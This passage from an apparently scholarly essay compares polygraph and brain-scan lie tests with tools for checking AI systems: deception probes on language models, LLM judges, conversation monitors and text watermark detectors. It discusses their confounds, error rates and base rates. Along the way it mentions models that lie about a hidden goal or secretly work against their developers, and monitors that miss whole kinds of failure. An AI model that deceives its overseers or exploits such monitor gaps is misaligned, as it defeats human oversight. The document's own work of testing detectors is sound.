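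Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks the rule-makers have focused on the wrong part of evidence law, and he would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. If a person had told the officer the same thing, the testimony would be hearsay, which courts generally exclude, with many exceptions. The advisory committee had doubted that hearsay law was the right tool, because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court, which can't be done with a program.

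## What a signal responds to

In *Cordoba* and *Semrau*, the judges mainly wanted to know how often a lie test is wrong. It also matters why a test is right, because a test that works for the wrong reason may stop working when circumstances change.

The National Research Council distinguishes several properties of a test, using airport X-ray machines as an example. Reliability means getting the same result each time. The machine shows the same knife when the bag goes through again or when another operator looks at the image. Criterion validity, or accuracy, means that the results match the truth in a set of trials, so that operators stop the bags with weapons and pass the rest. Construct validity is the degree to which a signal responds to the thing people want to measure rather than to something that accompanies it. The evidence for it is a tested explanation of how the signal works. Someone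 who knows how different materials look in an X-ray image can predict what a weapon will look like even if nobody has put one like it through the machine.

A test can have the first two properties without the third. Suppose that in the trials every bag with a weapon happened to be black, and no other bag was. A machine that detected black bags would be perfectly reliable and, in those trials, perfectly accurate.

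### Fear and surprise

The polygraph is supposed to detect lies through the arousal they cause, but many other things cause arousal. Meixner (2012), in *Liar, Liar, Jury's the Trier?*, imagines an examiner asking an honest man whether he cheated on his 2003 tax return and, for comparison, whether he has ever taken something that didn't belong to him. He may well lie about the second, but the tax question may still produce the stronger reaction because he knows it is the one that could get him prosecuted. The National Research Council adds that truthful people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe they are guilty.

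The review also describes an experiment that separates lying from personal significance. A person picks a card, then in one version denies having picked any of the cards, and so lies only about the chosen one. In the other version the person claims to have picked all of them, and so tells the truth only about the chosen one. The National Research Council reports that the response to the chosen card stands out in both versions, so the card trick from the pretest interview would apparently work just as well on someone telling the truth about the card.

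The polygraph can still be useful, since guilty people often do have more to fear from the relevant question. But its accuracy depends on how frightened the innocent people are, which varies from one setting to another.

The P300 has a similar problem. Farwell describes it as a kind of "Aha!" response to information that the person recognises as significant in the context of the crime. Meijer and colleagues object that any event that violates a person's expectations produces a P300. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers in Donchin's laboratory noticed that even frequent items occasionally produced one if they meant something to the participant. This observation led to the P300 test, but it also shows the test's limits, because a P300 indicates only that an item stood out and the examiner has to infer why. A suspect whose mother owned a similar necklace might react to the stolen one without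 ever having seen it.

The design of the concealed information test offers some protection. An examiner can first show the details to people who know nothing about the crime, and replace any that stand out to them. This won't catch a detail that has a private meaning for one suspect, but if the test uses several details, it's unlikely that many of them will. Meijer and colleagues think well of the test, but object to treating the P300 as a direct sign of memory.

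### Selfishness, memory and effort in the scanner

fMRI seemed to offer a way around the arousal problem, because it measures activity in the brain rather than sweat. But a brain region that is active during lying may be active during many other things. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, tested one such possibility directly, using two games that differed only in whether a selfish move required a lie.

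In both games, 33 participants in a scanner saw two ways of dividing money, such as $10 for themselves and $7 for a partner, or the reverse. The partner had to choose without seeing the amounts, so the participant sent a message. In the deception game, the message was a factual claim: "Option A will earn you more money than B." In the control game, it was only a wish: "I prefer that you choose option A." A selfish player could try to get the larger share in either game, but had to lie to do so only in the deception game.

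The team trained software on the deception game. Given one averaged scan of a person lying and one of the same person telling the truth, the software identified which was which 78.8 percent of the time. In the control game, where nobody had lied, it distinguished selfish from generous choices 69.7 percent of the time. The difference between the two figures was not statistically significant. The software did no better than chance at distinguishing lies from choices that were selfish but not deceptive.

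Lee and colleagues also tried to repair the predictor. It consisted of a list of weights **b**, one for each small cube of brain. From the control game they calculated a second list, **c**, of how strongly the activity in each cube went with selfish choices. In its simplest form, the correction subtracts from **b** the part that points in the direction of **c**:

**b**′ = **b** − ( (**c**·**b**) / (**c**·**c**) ) **c**.

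Since **c**·**b**′ is then zero, the corrected score no longer rises or falls with selfishness in the control data. For single decisions, the accuracy index for distinguishing lies from truths barely changed, from 0.566 to 0.560, and the corrected predictor could now separate lies from merely selfish choices, with an index of 0.533. The scans therefore seem to contain a very faint signal specific to deception.

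In older experiments, brain activity linked to lying could also have other causes. In Kozel's ring-and-watch design, the false "no" always concerned the object the participant had chosen and handled, so a difference between the two answers could come from memory. Gamer and colleagues had people memorise a banknote and a playing card and then look at them in the scanner among other items. The participants had nothing to lie about, yet the memorised items produced extra activity in frontal regions that earlier studies had linked to lying. *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow* reports on a mock theft in which participants believed that a lie detector was on for only part of the questioning. In two brain areas, activity rose during lies only when participants thought the detector was on.

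Effort is harder to remove, because a liar usually has to keep two versions of events in mind and hold back the true one, and a difficult honest answer can take as much effort. Rewards may also affect the signal. *Inhibition and cognitive workload during deception about planned behavior*, an EEG study, discusses an earlier experiment that found the opposite pattern in one brain wave, possibly because its participants earned a bonus for successful lies and so came to see the lie as the correct answer.

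A true statement can also be deceptive. *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions* counts a true message as deceptive when the sender expects the other player not to believe it. A perfect detector of false statements would miss this kind of deception.

### Two signals that agree on everything

Suppose a lab wants a cheap substitute for human approval of chatbot answers. Staff collect 1,000 answers that people have approved or rejected, and find two signals that match the human verdict every time. One tracks whether the answer is good, and the other whether it sounds confident. Both can match every verdict if the chatbot that wrote the answers sounds confident exactly when its answers are good.

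Let *q* be +1 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one, and let *t* be +1 for a confident tone and −1 for a hesitant one. Suppose a signal's score is *aq* + *bt*. The first signal has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and the second has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. In the calibration data *q* and *t* are always equal, so the score is (*a* + *b*)*q*, which is the same for both signals. More answers of this kind would not distinguish the signals, because the scores depend only on the sum of *a* and *b*.

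Staff therefore have to create the missing combinations, for instance by rewriting good answers hesitantly and bad ones confidently.

| Answer | Quality signal | Tone signal | Signal with *a* = 0.7, *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, confident | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Good, hesitant | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |
| Bad, confident | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
| Bad, hesitant | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The middle rows clearly show the tone signal's flaw. The mixed signal in the last column is harder to catch because it still ranks every good answer above every bad one. It fails a stricter test in which staff change only an answer's tone, because its score moves by 0.6 when it should not move at all.

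Staff also can't just ask the same people to judge the rewritten answers. If confident wording sways the raters too, the tone signal will still match their ratings. The test needs questions whose correct answers are known from another source.

### What activation probes read

Several research groups have run tests of this kind on activation probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined eight probes from earlier work, most of them trained on examples where truth was correlated with some other property. One possible confound was obedience to instructions. Chatbots normally follow instructions and tell the truth, so a probe might learn to detect either one.

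To separate truth from instruction-following, the team gave a model a sum, such as 7 + 6, and told it to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke this rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. A probe that detects truth should rate "(13)" as more truthful. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had an accuracy index between 0.03 and 0.39, worse than guessing. They tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful. The exception scored 0.96, but the team concluded that its ratings were generally reversed.

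The same paper tested the probes on role-play. The team told models to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected their false answers along with true answers from the ordinary assistant. Most earlier probes seemed to do well, with indexes from 0.86 to 0.94. But only the false answers followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. When the team placed the true and false answers after the same instruction, one probe's index fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44, while two others hardly changed.

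Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe, adding examples in which the model was told to answer falsely, so that the obedient answer was the false one. The probe scored 0.98 on the harder role-play test and a perfect 1 on all three tests for confounds. The role-play result is more impressive than the perfect scores, because the team had designed the training data to remove those three confounds. Caution is still warranted, because an earlier probe on another model, Gemma 4 31B, passed all three confound tests almost perfectly and then scored 0.17 on the harder role-play test. The team had not identified the other factor that caused this failure.

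Like the fMRI studies, many lie detection datasets rely on instructed lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an overall index of 0.98 for a detector on Llama 3.3 70B, but only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive answers in the test came from a model that had not been instructed to deceive. On those, the index was 0.72 for one version of the detector and 0.53 for another, while for instructed lies it stayed between 0.90 and 1. The overall index was high because nearly all the lies were instructed, and those were easier to detect. Some of the uninstructed answers may be poor examples of deception, though, because several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did.

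Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two deception probes for false alarms, using text that was false or deceptive on its face but fooled nobody, such as sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", or an actor rehearsing a character's lie. The probes flagged between 87 and 100 percent of such texts as deceptive. They flagged fewer than 36 percent when the model was translating or paraphrasing a lie, so the presence of a lie in the text does not fully explain the false alarms. The results cover only two probes on one model, but they suggest these probes respond largely to falsehood or a theatrical setting.

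In one test by Gupta and colleagues, the model spoke as a medieval peasant with medieval beliefs. The probe trained on role-play flagged 96 percent of these answers, and the other probe flagged 4 percent. Gupta and colleagues count every flag as an error, because the peasant is not trying to mislead anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues would want the probe to flag them, because they define a lie as anything that contradicts what the ordinary assistant believes, whichever character is speaking. They chose this definition for safety, since a user may be misinformed even when the model is playing a character. Each definition is defensible, but no probe can satisfy both, so a lab has to choose one before it can say whether a probe works.

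Polygraph screening at the US Department of Energy had the same ambiguity. Among the first 2,000 employees tested, 85 reacted strongly and then admitted minor security infractions. Officials told the National Research Council that the programme was looking for serious breaches, which would make these people false alarms, but examiners seemed to count them as successes.

"Deception" may also be too broad a target for one probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared probes for many kinds of deception and found that their scores fell into five clusters. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies, among others, had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97, while those from the counterfeiting probe did not cluster with any others. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more encouraging results from probes trained on an unusually diverse set of falsehoods. They worked well on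 unfamiliar material, including models that lied about a hidden goal, a setting where earlier probes had failed. Varied training data make it less likely that lying always coincides with some other feature, such as obedience.

### LLM judges and the bodies of raters

An LLM judge's results can depend heavily on which model is the judge. Gupta and colleagues looked at research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in general. Researchers in this area often have an LLM judge score answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and count low-scoring answers as misaligned. Gupta's team had two judges score the same answers from one model. The share counted as misaligned was 3.72 percent with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 8.02 percent with GPT-5 mini.

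The cut-off also mattered. For another model, the misaligned share was 26.87 percent if a score of exactly 30 counted as acceptable and 42 percent if it didn't, so the judge must have given that score very often. Averaging the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, produced 32.71 percent under either rule. This fixes the reliability problem, but the result may still measure the wrong thing. For example, the prompt in these studies included the sentence "I am worried it might be harmful for humans," which may lower the judge's scores.

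Gupta and colleagues found a clearer failure of construct validity in DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios for measuring deception. In one, a client asks the model to show tax auditors a certificate for a $50,000 donation. Only the judge's instructions state that the donation never happened, so a model that helps is marked deceptive for passing on something it had no reason to doubt. In 27 of the scenarios, at least one version of the prompt had a gap like this, although the benchmark's makers reported 97.1 percent agreement between the judge and people.

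Length, style and authorship should be tested in the same way as tone in the thought experiment. A judge that scores its own answers higher may be biased, or it may write better answers. To find out which, a lab has to compare those scores with the ones the judge gives to equally good answers from other sources. To test for length and style, the lab has to pad or restyle an answer without changing its content.

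The same goes for signals from raters' bodies. Chang and colleagues predicted preferences partly from reading time. People spend longer on an answer when they like it, but also when it is long, confusing or full of unfamiliar words. Researchers could check for this by predicting the preferences from text features alone, such as length and difficulty, and measuring how much the gaze data add. The brain responses used to train robots raise a problem familiar from the P300. A person who sees a robot take an unexpected turn may react to the surprise, even if the turn was a good one. Experimenters could test this by including good surprises and predictable mistakes.

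### Validating a test without a theory

Some people will find these requirements too strict, since it may not matter why a test works if it gives the right answer in trial after trial. The National Research Council partly agrees. It says that a set of physiological measures could be accurate enough to be useful in certain settings even without good support for the theory behind it. The argument is stronger for AI because a lab can run far more trials than any polygraph researcher could. *Telling FIBS* is encouraging here, since its probes improved through broader data rather than through a theory of how models represent lies.

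The National Research Council replies that accuracy figures apply only to the conditions of the trials. A polygraph that performs well in a mock crime works "for people like the examinees in situations like the mock crime". Whether it works for a trained spy, or for someone from another culture, depends on how similar those cases are to the trials, and nobody can judge that without some idea of what the test responds to. More trials can settle particular cases, but no one can test every kind of person and situation.

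Lee and colleagues mention pregnancy tests, which detect a hormone rather than pregnancy itself. That is good enough for the general population, but the tests perform badly in a group that includes patients with certain cancers, which raise the same hormone. Because doctors know what the test responds to, they know which patients to be careful with. A doctor who had only the accuracy figure would have no reason to interpret those patients' results differently.

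How much theory a lab needs depends on how closely its trials can match the intended use. A lab can test a filter for a common type of request on a fresh sample of real traffic every week, and the filter's record on those tests may be enough. A probe for a model that secretly works against its developers needs more theory, because the lab may have no confirmed examples to test it on. That theory could start with a list of other things that might produce the same reading, such as obedience, role-play or an unlikely answer, and an experiment that separates each of them from deception. It need not fully explain the model's internals.

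## Known error rates and rare events

The third Daubert factor concerns a technique's error rate, but a lie test has at least two, one for liars and one for truthful people, and both change with the threshold. What a result means for one person also depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of liars in the group tested. So a correct figure can still mislead a judge or a lab about how far to trust the test.

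### The polygraph's record

The National Research Council compiled the polygraph studies that met its criteria. The laboratory studies supplied 52 datasets with 3,099 examinations. The median accuracy index across these datasets was 0.86, and the middle half fell between 0.81 and 0.91. Only seven field studies, which used the case files of police agencies and examiners, met the criteria. They covered 582 tests and had a median index of 0.89.

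An index of 0.86 means that the polygraph is far better than guessing, but not that 86 percent of its results are correct, since that percentage depends on the threshold and the base rate. The committee judged accuracy to be "well above chance, though well below perfection" when the test concerns a specific incident and the people taking it have no training in beating it. It also thought the figures probably overstated accuracy in real investigations.

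Accuracy varied widely around the median. Among studies with a threshold that flagged roughly 10 percent of truthful people, the share of liars caught ranged from 43 to 100 percent. Where the threshold flagged 30 percent, the share ranged from about 64 to 100 percent. Some of this variation is chance, because the median laboratory dataset had only 48 people. But the margins of error of many studies did not overlap, so chance cannot explain all of it. The committee found that sample size, study quality and source of funding did not explain it either. Concealed information tests did slightly better than comparison question tests, with a median of 0.88 against 0.85, but the difference could be chance. Newer studies were no more accurate than older ones.

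For a court, this spread is a bigger problem than the median. If a judge asks how often a polygraph misses liars, published studies support answers ranging from "never" to "more than half the time". Because nobody knows which features of a study produce the good results, nobody can say which study the judge's case resembles.

### Inconclusive results

In 34 of the laboratory studies, examiners could also call a result inconclusive, which makes it easy to overstate a test's accuracy. Suppose 50 liars and 50 truthful people take a test. In each group, the examiner classifies 30 people correctly and 5 incorrectly, and calls the other 15 results inconclusive. The test's reported accuracy then depends on how the researchers treat the 30 inconclusive results.

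| Treatment of inconclusive results | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 86% | 14% | 86% |
| Count them as passes | 60% | 10% | 75% |
| Count them as flags | 90% | 40% | 75% |

The top row has the best figures, but its test gives no answer for 30 people out of 100. An examiner could improve those figures further just by declaring more of the hard cases inconclusive. To address this, the National Research Council calculated the other two rows for each study, which gives two pairs of error rates instead of one.

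A middle category is reasonable if the cases in it are handled sensibly. Google DeepMind's team set two thresholds for its probes and had an LLM check whatever fell between them. The relevant error rates for such a system are those of the probe and the LLM together, over all the traffic. A lab that reports only how well the probe did on the clear cases leaves out any errors on the cases in between.

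### When real cases are rare

The polygraph studies mostly concerned specific incidents, and usually about half of the people tested were guilty, whereas almost nobody is guilty in security screening. The National Research Council calculated how this difference would affect a test given to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than it thought the polygraph could achieve.

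With a threshold low enough to catch 8 of the 10 spies, the test also flags 1,598 loyal employees, so only 0.5 percent of the 1,606 people who fail are spies. A higher threshold reduces the false alarms to 39 but catches only 2 spies, so even then fewer than 1 in 20 of the 41 people who fail are spies.

The stricter version classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but passing everyone would be correct 99.9 percent of the time, because only 1 employee in 1,000 is a spy. An employer also learns very little when someone passes the strict test, since about 1 in 1,245 of those who pass is a spy.

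The share of flagged cases that are real is called the positive predictive value. If π is the base rate, *s* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

positive predictive value = π*s* / ( π*s* + (1 − π)*f* ).

The trouble comes from the term (1 − π)*f*. When real cases are rare, 1 − π is almost 1, so nearly the whole population can produce false alarms, while only a tiny part of it can produce true ones.

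The same arithmetic applies to AI monitoring on a larger scale. Suppose a monitor reads a million conversations, of which 1 in 10,000 is an attempt at something dangerous, and it detects 95 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. This is a much better test than any polygraph, but it would flag 9,999 harmless conversations along with 95 of the 100 dangerous ones. The table compares these results with the polygraph figures and adds the low polygraph threshold applied to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty.

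| Test and population | Real cases | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph, low threshold, 10,000 employees | 10 | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph, strict threshold, 10,000 employees | 10 | 2 | 39 | 4.9% |
| Polygraph, low threshold, 10,000 suspects | 5,000 | 4,000 | 800 | 83% |
| AI monitor, 1 million conversations | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

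The polygraph with the low threshold has the same error rates for employees and for suspects. Yet a suspect who fails is probably guilty, while an employee who fails is almost certainly innocent. An agency that learned to trust the polygraph in criminal investigations would be badly misled if it trusted the results as much when screening employees.

The lab would gain little from improving the detection rate, since going from 95 to 100 percent would catch only five more real cases. For half of the flags to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500. The false positive rate also depends on whether the lab counts messages or conversations. If the monitor checks each message separately and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, a harmless conversation of 20 messages has an 18 percent chance of at least one flag, assuming the errors are independent.

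The monitor is still useful. About one in 106 flagged conversations is dangerous, compared with one in 10,000 conversations overall. A flag is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a conversation, but not to ban its author automatically.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Using Imaging to Identify Deceit* proposes that scientists measure the error rates and that judges or legislators set the threshold, since the threshold is a policy choice. In a lab, the team that built a probe would report its error rates at several thresholds, along with the best available estimate of the base rate, and someone responsible for the consequences would choose the threshold. If the team reports only a single accuracy figure, that person can't choose, because the team has already picked the threshold.

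### The six percent in Semrau's report

Steven Laken, who scanned Lorne Semrau's brain, had to explain why one of the scans had come out as deceptive. He reported that a positive result "in a person purporting to tell the truth" was accurate only 6 percent of the time. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010), this figure was a specificity that Laken based on the mock sabotage study. Stranch understood this as the chance that a truthful person passes.

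Laken presented the figure as the chance that a person who fails the test is lying. That chance can't be calculated from the figure without also knowing the base rate of lying and how often the test catches liars.

This example assumes that the test catches every liar. If 50 people in 100 are lying, it flags all 50, along with 47 of the 50 truthful people, so 52 percent of those it flags are liars. If 90 in 100 are lying, the figure is 91 percent, and if 10 in 100 are lying, it is 11 percent. Because the test flags nearly everybody, a flag adds very little to what was already known from the share of liars in the group.

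Laken could fairly have argued that the failed scan was worthless as evidence of lying, but his version was much more favourable to Semrau. If a positive result were right only 6 percent of the time, 94 percent of the people who failed would be truthful, so failing the test would be strong evidence of honesty.

His claim that a pass like the one on the final scan is "100% accurate" for a truthful person has a related fault. A truthful person's pass is correct by definition, however bad the test is, so the claim is no evidence of how often liars pass, which the court needed to know.

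Mistakes of this kind are easy to pass on. Yarkoni's (2010) blog post, *fMRI, not coming to a courtroom near you so soon after all*, welcomed the recommendation to exclude the scans but took the 6 percent to be the test's positive predictive value. Yarkoni noticed that such a low value would be very strange, since people accused of serious fraud probably lie fairly often, and suggested that the test was badly calibrated. The simpler explanation was that the report had mislabelled the number.

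### Correcting an LLM judge's score

When a lab uses a signal to estimate an overall figure, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct, it doesn't need to know which individual answers the judge got wrong. The judge's errors still matter, though, because they generally don't cancel out, even over thousands of answers.

Let θ be the true share of correct answers. Let *s* be the judge's sensitivity, the share of correct answers that it passes, and *c* its specificity, the share of incorrect answers that it fails. The judge passes some correct answers and some incorrect ones, so the pass rate it reports, *p*, is on average

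*p* = θ*s* + (1 − θ)(1 − *c*).

Solving for θ gives

θ = ( *p* + *c* − 1 ) / ( *s* + *c* − 1 ).

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The same correction can be applied to a judge that grades answers. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 and passes 60 percent of the answers, the estimated share that should pass is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.70, or about 57 percent.

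An error of three points is modest, but the size and direction of the error depend on how good the model is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which overrates any model whose true score is below 75 percent and underrates any model above that. An imperfect judge pulls every score towards a middle value, which makes models look more alike than they are. With the judge in the earlier example, a real improvement of 10 points would show up as 7.

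To use the correction, a lab must estimate *s* and *c* by having people grade some of the same answers as the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty this adds. Suppose people have graded 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, and the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity are 0.90 and 0.80. Even if the judge then grades a million answers, the 95 percent interval around the estimate of 57 percent runs from roughly 50 to 64 percent, and narrowing it would require more human grading.

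*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of review items that GPT-5.4 had sorted into similar and not similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. But three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false positive rate between about 1 and 9 percent. If the model labelled 10 percent of all the pairs similar, the true share could be as low as 1 percent or as high as 10. The researchers allowed for this by recalculating their estimates 10,000 times with varying error rates. They also had to assume that the error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs.

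Correcting a judge's reported failure rate for the failures it misses doesn't work when it reports none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that monitored an AI agent handling customer transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that occurred, and in one batch it reported a failure rate of zero. If it had reported 2 percent, dividing by 0.2 would have given a rough estimate of 10 percent, but zero divided by 0.2 is still zero. The paper concludes that a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people have checked some of the cases themselves. A long run of clean results would be informative if the judge missed failures at random, but a judge that can't recognise a certain kind of failure will miss it every time.

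### Rankings that come out backwards

Labs often care less about a model's exact score than about which of two models is better. A judge's errors don't change this ranking if its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models.

Suppose they aren't. Model A gets 60 percent of its answers right, and for its answers the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. Model B gets 55 percent right, and for its answers the figures are 0.95 and 0.80. The judge's scores will be

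- A: 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.55
- B: 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.61

The worse model scores six points higher. Both sets of error rates look respectable, and grading more answers would only make the lab more confident in the wrong ranking.

Errors are likely to be unequal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges inflate the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. If the judge and the model make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as right. The judge also underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks some of their correct answers as wrong. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4, as a judge, favoured models from its own provider and that judges tended to prefer whichever answer came second. Collecting more comparisons does not remove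 either bias.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in real data where two LLM judges ranked two small models in the wrong order. The models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers, so Fiedler could check the judges against the truth. Gemma was better by 4.8 percentage points, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and both 95 percent intervals excluded a tie.

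The standard correction made things worse when Fiedler applied it to both models' scores with a single set of error rates. Gemma came out 33 points behind Qwen with one judge and 22 points behind with the other. The correction divides by *s* + *c* − 1, called Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The two judges' indexes were only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch between the assumed error rates and the real ones.

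Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the confident wrong answer but left intervals too wide to be useful. Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts from each model's average human grade and uses the judge only to refine it, giving a worse judge less weight. This put Gemma ahead, though by 13 to 15 points instead of 5.

Fiedler's results qualify the advice of Lee, Zeng and colleagues, who prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it stays accurate even when the mix of new answers differs from the mix people graded. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also derives that correction, along with alternatives that give less uncertain estimates from the same number of human grades. The advantage Lee, Zeng and colleagues claim for Rogan–Gladen requires the judge's errors to depend only on whether an answer is correct. A judge that also responds to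 tone, length or family resemblance breaks this condition, and the formula can't correct the errors that result.

A lab should have people grade some answers from every model it compares, and publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model. Fiedler suggests treating a large difference in these rates between models as a warning and making a weaker claim. Comparisons can still be wrong without such a difference. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and the judges' error rates did not differ significantly between them, yet both judges scored Gemma about 4 points lower, and the shared correction roughly doubled the gap for one judge.

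### What a clean record proves

Developers sometimes report that a test has made no errors at all. How much this proves depends on the number of trials. If a test's true error rate is *e* and its decisions are independent, the chance of *n* correct decisions in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a test makes no errors in 48 decisions, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its error rate is 6 percent. A test that is wrong about once in 17 times still has a 1 in 20 chance of getting 48 right in a row. When no errors are observed, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

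That reading is optimistic because a lie test has two error rates. If half of the 48 people were lying, each rate rests on 24 decisions, and its upper bound is about 12 percent. If several decisions concerned the same person, they are not independent, and the record is even weaker evidence.

By the same approximation, the lab would have to run the AI monitor described above on about 31,500 conversations known to be harmless, without a single false alarm, to show that its false positive rate is below 1 in 10,500. This is feasible for an AI lab, though it never was for polygraph researchers. The detection rate is harder to validate because there are few real attacks to test the monitor on. If it caught all 20 attacks in a test, its true miss rate could still be 14 percent.

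Small users cannot produce such evidence. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reviewed the New York courts' rules and guidance on AI and found that they repeatedly call for error rates that do not exist, and that legal aid programmes are expected to track their own. A clinic that checks 48 AI-drafted documents and finds no errors can conclude only that the tool's current version probably fails on less than 6 percent of similar documents.

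### Watermark detectors and unstable error rates

All these calculations assume that a test has a stable error rate. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, give an example where this assumption is doubtful. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In the simplest kind, software makes a language model favour words on a list, and a detector with access to the list checks whether a text contains more of them than chance would produce. Tamim and Khan tested three methods, KGW, Unigram and SynthID-Text, against the Daubert factors. They used an open-source version of SynthID-Text, not the one that Google runs.

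The detectors missed most of the watermarked texts, even though the texts were unaltered. Out of 30 texts for each method, KGW's detector missed 21, Unigram's missed 25 and SynthID's missed 24. KGW's miss rate is only a rough estimate, with a 95 percent interval from 52 to 83 percent.

SynthID is also an extreme example of the problem with inconclusive results. Its detector can return "uncertain", and it did so for all 24 of the texts it missed. Excluding those texts would raise its score to six out of six.

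False alarms were rarer. The KGW and Unigram detectors flagged none of 237 unwatermarked texts, though by the formula Tamim and Khan used, the true rate could still be up to 1.6 percent. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays could wrongly accuse 160 students. The SynthID detector wrongly flagged 10 of 184 texts, including a sentence people use for typing practice.

These numbers change easily. Moving SynthID's threshold by 10 percent in either direction reversed 93.6 percent of its verdicts. Tamim and Khan also cite an earlier evaluation in which, under the same attack, KGW's detector caught 86 percent of watermarked texts from one model and 33 percent from another. After an AI model paraphrased the texts, the detectors missed the watermark in 199 of the 200 cases where they had initially found it.

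Text length probably also matters a great deal. The test texts were only 50 tokens long, and the KGW and Unigram detectors required a count of favoured tokens four standard deviations above chance. If half of all tokens are on the favoured list, a 50-token text needs about 39 of them to reach that threshold, or 78 percent. A 200-token text needs about 128, or 64 percent, which is much easier to achieve. The high miss rates on these short texts therefore do not show that watermarks fail on long documents. Interpreting a detector's error rate requires knowing the length of the text, the model, the threshold and any changes made to the text after it was generated.

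The detectors always gave the same text the same score. Tamim and Khan accept that researchers can measure error rates for any one configuration, but they argue that an expert witness could not apply those rates to a disputed text whose history nobody knows. They therefore conclude that all three methods fail the third Daubert factor.

They also built a scoring system for such evidence, with 12 criteria worth up to 5 points each and three conditions every method must meet. Unigram missed more watermarks than either of the other methods, yet it met all three conditions and scored 40 out of 60, just enough for a "conditionally" ready rating. The condition on error rates requires that they be documented and that others can calculate them, but sets no limit on how high they may be.

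## The truth a signal is checked against

To find out how often a test is wrong, researchers need the right answer from a source other than the test. This answer is called the ground truth, and it is much harder to get for lie tests than for DNA tests. Researchers can stage lies or wait for liars to confess, but then they learn how well the test works on staged lies and confessed crimes, which may differ from the cases in which people want to use it.

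AI labs have both problems. To validate a deception probe, a lab needs examples that it is sure are deceptive. A lab that wants to replace human graders may find that the graders disagree and that nobody can say who is right.

### Mock crimes

The National Research Council found 194 studies of polygraph accuracy, but only 57 met minimal scientific standards and contained usable figures. The great majority were laboratory studies. Researchers had some volunteers commit a pretend crime, so they knew for certain who was lying, but little depended on the result. Only one laboratory study of specific incidents had stakes that affected the volunteers' lives outside the laboratory, and it was too small to be useful.

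The National Research Council judged that laboratory studies overestimate the polygraph's accuracy. Polygraph examiners argue that the studies underestimate it because the stakes are low, and a real thief, who is more afraid of being caught, should react more strongly. The Council found no compelling theory or clear evidence for this claim. A stronger reaction is plausible for the guilty, but an innocent suspect also has more to fear from a real accusation, and that fear would produce more false alarms.

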